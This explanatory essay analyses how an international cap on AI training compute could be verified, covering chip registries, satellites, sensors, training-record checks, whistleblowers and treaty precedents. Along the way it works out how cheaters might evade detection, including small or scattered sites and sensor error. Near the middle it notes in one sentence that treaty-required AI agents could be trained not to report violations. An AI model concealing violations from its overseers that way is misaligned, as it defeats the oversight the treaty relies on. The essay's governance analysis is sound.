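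The argument depends on whether a government would carry out its threat to sabotage a rival's AI project. Suppose, for illustration, that the project has a 20% chance of making the rival dominant, and that sabotage has a 50% chance of stopping the project and a 10% chance of starting a war. Sabotage then reduces the chance of being dominated by 10 percentage points and adds a 10% chance of war, so it makes sense only if domination would be worse than the war. A leader would have to guess all these numbers, probably in a hurry and from incomplete intelligence.

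Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence soon after the paper came out. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, a country would have to strike first over something its rival might do later. Waiting for proof could make the strike too late, while acting early could start a war over a project that would have failed anyway.

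Deterrence also requires much of the same information as an agreement, since a country can't sabotage a project it hasn't found. But fear of sabotage gives both sides a reason to hide and disperse their data centres, whereas an agreement could reward them for declaring those sites. The two approaches overlap because Scher and colleagues would let coalition members disrupt a forbidden project if sanctions failed to stop it.

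### How big a forbidden training run would be

Most verification plans start from chips because a frontier training run needs so many of them. A 100-day run of 10²⁷ operations would need about 290,000 chips if each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of an H100's top speed. If each chip took 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the site would be hard to hide because it would draw about 400 megawatts, as much as roughly 340,000 average American homes.

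Lower caps are a different matter.

| Operations in the run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | Would a satellite reveal the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 megawatts | No |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | Probably not |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | Yes, unless the owner hides it well |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 megawatts | Yes |

The caps that would do most to restrain AI are therefore the hardest to enforce from outside. Anyone evading a cap could also use fewer chips by training for longer. Over 400 days, the largest run in the table needs only about 72,000 chips and 100 megawatts. Proposals by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues would partly prevent this by also limiting how fast a cluster of chips may calculate. Aguirre's limit is 10²⁰ operations a second, slightly less than the 290,000 chips in the example sustain.

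### Methods of checking and what they expose

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspectors' job into four questions. Did a data centre's owner do the work it declared? Did that work obey the rules? Were the declared data centres used for anything else? Does the owner have undeclared data centres? A government that wants to cheat will choose the violation inspectors are least likely to notice. If inspectors would catch three kinds of cheating 95% of the time and the fourth only 30% of the time, the chance of detection is therefore 30%.

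| Method | What it can detect | What it exposes about the inspected side | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres | Location and rough size | In use |
| Power records | Large, steady electrical loads | Other heavy users, perhaps military ones | Usable if power companies cooperate |
| Chip registry | Chips missing from declared sites | Who owns how many chips, and where | Practical for new chips, patchy for old ones |
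| Visits by inspectors | Undeclared or altered equipment | Layout and suppliers | Usable once both sides agree |
| Security features on chips | Which model, code and data a chip used | Potentially everything, if someone breaks the encryption | Features exist, but not secure enough |
| Network taps beside chips | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | Samples of models and data | Needs development |
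| Power and heat sensors beside chips | Large amounts of undeclared computing | Rough patterns of use | Needs development |
| Re-running training records | A false account of a declared run | Models, data and code, unless both sides secure the computer | Tried in research, not between rivals |
| Interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Whatever employees let slip | Usable now, reliability unknown |
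| Whistleblower schemes | Violations that employees know about | Whatever employees choose to report | Usable now, reliability unknown |

### Satellites and power records

Satellites are useful mainly because they can monitor sites without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which Joshua Clymer's image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Larger sites are easier to detect mainly because of their cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt site usually has rows of cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd beside a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same rooftop equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The test was small and used only public images, so intelligence agencies can probably do better.

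Ten megawatts can power about 7,100 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each. In 100 days, those chips could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than it took to train GPT-4. Satellite monitoring alone could therefore verify compliance with a cap of 10²⁷ operations, but not one of 10²⁵.

Power records help to narrow down which buildings might be data centres. A data centre draws a large, almost constant load, which few other buildings do apart from cryptocurrency mines and some factories. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough for inspectors to look into each one. But a data centre using 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 70 chips, cannot be picked out from millions of ordinary businesses.

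Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could completely rule out that a government was hiding a facility with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, although the upper end would be difficult to hide. With 100,000 chips, a run of 10²⁷ operations would take about 290 days.

### Chip registries and China's own production

A registry would track each AI chip from the factory until it was destroyed, and inspectors would visit a random sample of them. If an owner had secretly moved 5% of its chips, checking 60 at random would find at least one missing about 95% of the time. The method works because few companies make advanced AI processors and fast memory. Counting chips also reveals less than examining the software, since it doesn't show how to build a model.

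Older chips are the main gap. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would identify many of these but still leave about a million unaccounted for, more than three times the number in the example. That figure indicates how much a hidden cluster could hold, but it isn't evidence that one exists, because the chips are probably scattered among many owners.

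Export controls make this count both easier and harder. When Washington licenses H200 sales to China, the chips must pass through an American laboratory, where officials could record each one. Under the November rule on rented compute, the Commerce Department should also learn which foreign data centres serve Chinese companies. But anyone in China holding smuggled chips has good reason not to declare them, so registering them would probably require an amnesty. All these records also go to Washington, and Beijing would want equally good information about chips in Virginia and Texas.

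Controls also push Chinese buyers towards Chinese chips, which Americans can't count through sales records. If the 600,000 Ascend chips that Huawei reportedly planned to make in 2026 ran as efficiently as the chips in the example, they could complete the run of 10²⁷ operations in about 60 days, even though each is slower than an H200. If inspectors missed a tenth of them, those chips could do about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, roughly eight times the number used to train GPT-4.

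An agreement would therefore need inspectors inside the factories that make Huawei's chips, or at least at their gates. Huawei has spent years concealing its suppliers and production from American sanctions officials, who would now receive the inspectors' figures. Beijing might ask Washington to promise not to use the figures for new sanctions, but American officials would still have the information. Inspectors could instead estimate the maximum output of these chips from China's supply of fast memory, though that estimate will become less reliable as Chinese factories make more of the memory.

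Most published plans do not adequately address these problems. All eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include ways to control declared chips, but two contain no method for finding hidden ones.

### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors who visit a data centre can count its machines, check that nobody has altered them and confirm that some are switched off, but they can't see what the machines are computing. The same chips can train a forbidden model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. If inspectors connect their own equipment to find out which, they may be able to copy a model worth billions of dollars.

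One way to check compliance is to have AI chips produce verifiable records of what they run. Many already have features that load only approved software and keep data encrypted during processing. With suitable software, a chip could sign a certificate identifying the model, code and data it used without disclosing their contents. No other method would give such exact information, but this one would require each government to trust the other's chips. Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia over possible backdoors, and Americans would be no more willing to trust a certificate from Huawei.

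The security record justifies their doubts. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's features of this kind in 2024, and in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Nobody can repair a flaw in a chip's circuits after the chip is made. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

Devices installed beside the chips avoid some of this problem, because both governments could agree on a simple design and take samples apart. A network tap records some of the data that passes between chips, and an inspector compares it with what the declared work should produce. Other sensors measure power or heat. If a site uses much more electricity than its declared work needs, it is probably doing something else.

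Sensor readings are only approximate. If the sensors at the 400-megawatt site had an error of 5%, the owner could use about 14,500 chips without anyone noticing. In 100 days, these chips could do 5 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice the number used to train GPT-4. Large sites would therefore need very accurate sensors, or a cap high enough that any undetected computing would be harmless.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think engineers could design and install verification devices such as network taps within months if governments made a serious effort, whereas new features on chips would take years. That may be optimistic for the best network taps, because Baker and colleagues found that these would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment next to the chips. Engineers have since made progress on simpler taps. *Fingerprinting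 All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster without a processor that both sides trust. It does not address clusters that their owners have not declared.

### Re-running pieces of a training run

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes the best-known way to check a declared training run. Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights they are working on. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data behind it, so the owner can't later invent a different history of the run.

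The check has four steps:

1. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and lodges their fingerprints with the inspectors.
2. Afterwards it hands over the saved weights, the training data and the code.
3. The inspectors pick some intervals at random and repeat that part of the training.
4. They compare their weights with the saved ones. Small differences are normal, because chips do not always add numbers in the same order, but large ones mean that the record is false.

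As with the chip registry, 60 random checks would probably expose a record in which 5% of the intervals were false. For a run with 10,000 intervals, those checks would use less than 1% of the original computing. But researchers have found ways to fake convincing records, so inspectors need additional tests. Even an honest record of one run would not reveal a second run that the developer never disclosed, so inspectors also need sensors and a chip registry.

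A company such as OpenAI would normally refuse to hand over its weights and data. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest a neutral data centre that both governments would build and guard together. The developer would send its encrypted files there, the inspectors would send their tests, and only the verdict would leave the centre. Such a centre would be a very attractive target for spies, because it would handle the best models of both countries. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is still hopeful that tools of this kind can check compliance without exposing secrets.

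Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that governments could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious work. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that international proposals still depended on technology that did not exist at the required standard. An agreement signed in early 2027 would therefore have to rely at first on satellite monitoring, counts of new chips, site visits and interviews.

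### Employees as a source of evidence

Checks that rely on information from people are the quickest to set up. Inspectors could interview engineers separately and compare their accounts, or meet them regularly to give them a chance to report violations. National intelligence agencies would look for informants in any case.

Secrets are hard to keep when many people know them. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%. With 30 people, it would be 26%. AI could reduce the number of people involved, because a company whose agents do most of the work needs fewer engineers. Baker and colleagues mention that treaty members could require AI agents to report violations themselves, but someone willing to break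 the treaty could train the agents not to.

Researchers disagree about how much to rely on this evidence. Baker and colleagues count interviews and whistleblowers as separate layers of verification that could each, in principle, cover every kind of violation, but they call the reliability of such evidence unclear. Harack and colleagues would not let an agreement depend on them alone. The second view seems safer for a US–China agreement, because an engineer on a secret government project in either country would risk prison by talking to the other side's inspectors. For a small, carefully chosen team, the 1% in the example could be close to zero.

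### How better methods and scattered sites weaken the count

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a developer could match the 10²⁷-operation run with about 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations, using 10,700 chips and 15 megawatts for 100 days. After four years, the developer would need only 5 megawatts, too little for satellites to detect the site reliably. A cap would therefore have to fall every year to keep the same models out of reach, and it would soon apply to sites too small to monitor.

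Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would reluctantly ban research into such improvements. They think the ban could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it. But a new algorithm can fit on a few pages, and an inspector who interviewed its inventor closely enough to recognise it would also learn it. Baker and colleagues accept that caps will eventually fail and would use the time before then to prepare defences against whatever becomes possible.

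A developer can also spread one training run over many sites. Matching the example would take about 41 sites of 10 megawatts each. Training across long distances used to be very inefficient, but the loss is shrinking, and Harack and colleagues assume that it will become minor. Using more sites also raises the risk of discovery, since each one adds builders, suppliers and staff. If each site had an independent 10% chance of discovery, inspectors would almost certainly find at least one of the 41, and even at 2% they would do so more than half the time. They might still mistake a site they found for an ordinary small data centre. Chip registries work better than satellites against this tactic, because inspectors can detect that a chip is missing without knowing where the owner has put it.

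The shift of computing from training models to running them may weaken caps on training the most. Recent models give better answers when they work through a problem at length, so a company can train a model below the cap and then make it more capable by using more computing for each answer. Training has also come to look more like use. In one common method, the model attempts a problem thousands of times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which from outside looks much like running a busy chatbot service. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10²³ operations for training that builds on an existing model, but to enforce it, inspectors would have to distinguish such training from ordinary use.

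A limit on using AI to improve AI would be hard to check because inspectors would need to know what AI agents were working on. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, amodo writes that inspection tools could let both countries slow such work without trusting each other. For now, inspectors could probably tell that a company was using 100,000 chips for something other than serving customers, but they could not easily tell whether its agents were designing drugs or a better AI.

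### Missile inspectors and the biological weapons convention

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is an example of how thorough inspection can support an arms agreement. Harack and colleagues credit new ways of checking missiles with making such agreements possible. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missiles were and destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Inspectors watched the destruction, made visits at short notice and kept a permanent post outside a missile factory in each country. Both countries shared the locations of some of their most important bases because they cared more about confirming the other's cuts than about keeping those locations secret.

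Inspection posts outside factories would work well for chips, because inspectors could count what left without seeing how anyone made it. But violations would be harder to prove than under the INF Treaty, which banned a whole class of missiles. Finding one such missile proved cheating, whereas inspectors who found an AI chip would still need to know how its owner used it. The right to inspect also ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided. When Washington later accused Russia of building a banned missile, it had to rely on its own intelligence, and Moscow denied the charge. An AI treaty would need inspections for as long as its limits lasted.

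The biological weapons convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has no inspections. A member that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia each have a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992.

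Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. American officials said that it would not catch determined cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. Both objections also apply to inspecting AI data centres. Even without inspections, the convention made biological weapons disreputable. The United States lost little by trusting other countries' promises because it had given up its own programme before the treaty existed. A country that stopped training frontier models while relying on an unchecked promise could lose much more.

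Training a frontier AI model now takes a large, visible industrial site, as missile production does. Biological weapons are harder to detect because they need only a laboratory that could equally well make vaccines. If the computing needed for a dangerous model keeps falling by a factor of three a year, AI training will move towards being as hard to detect as biological weapons production within a few years. A cap would therefore be much easier to check if the two governments agreed on one soon, although the best tools for checking it are still several years away.
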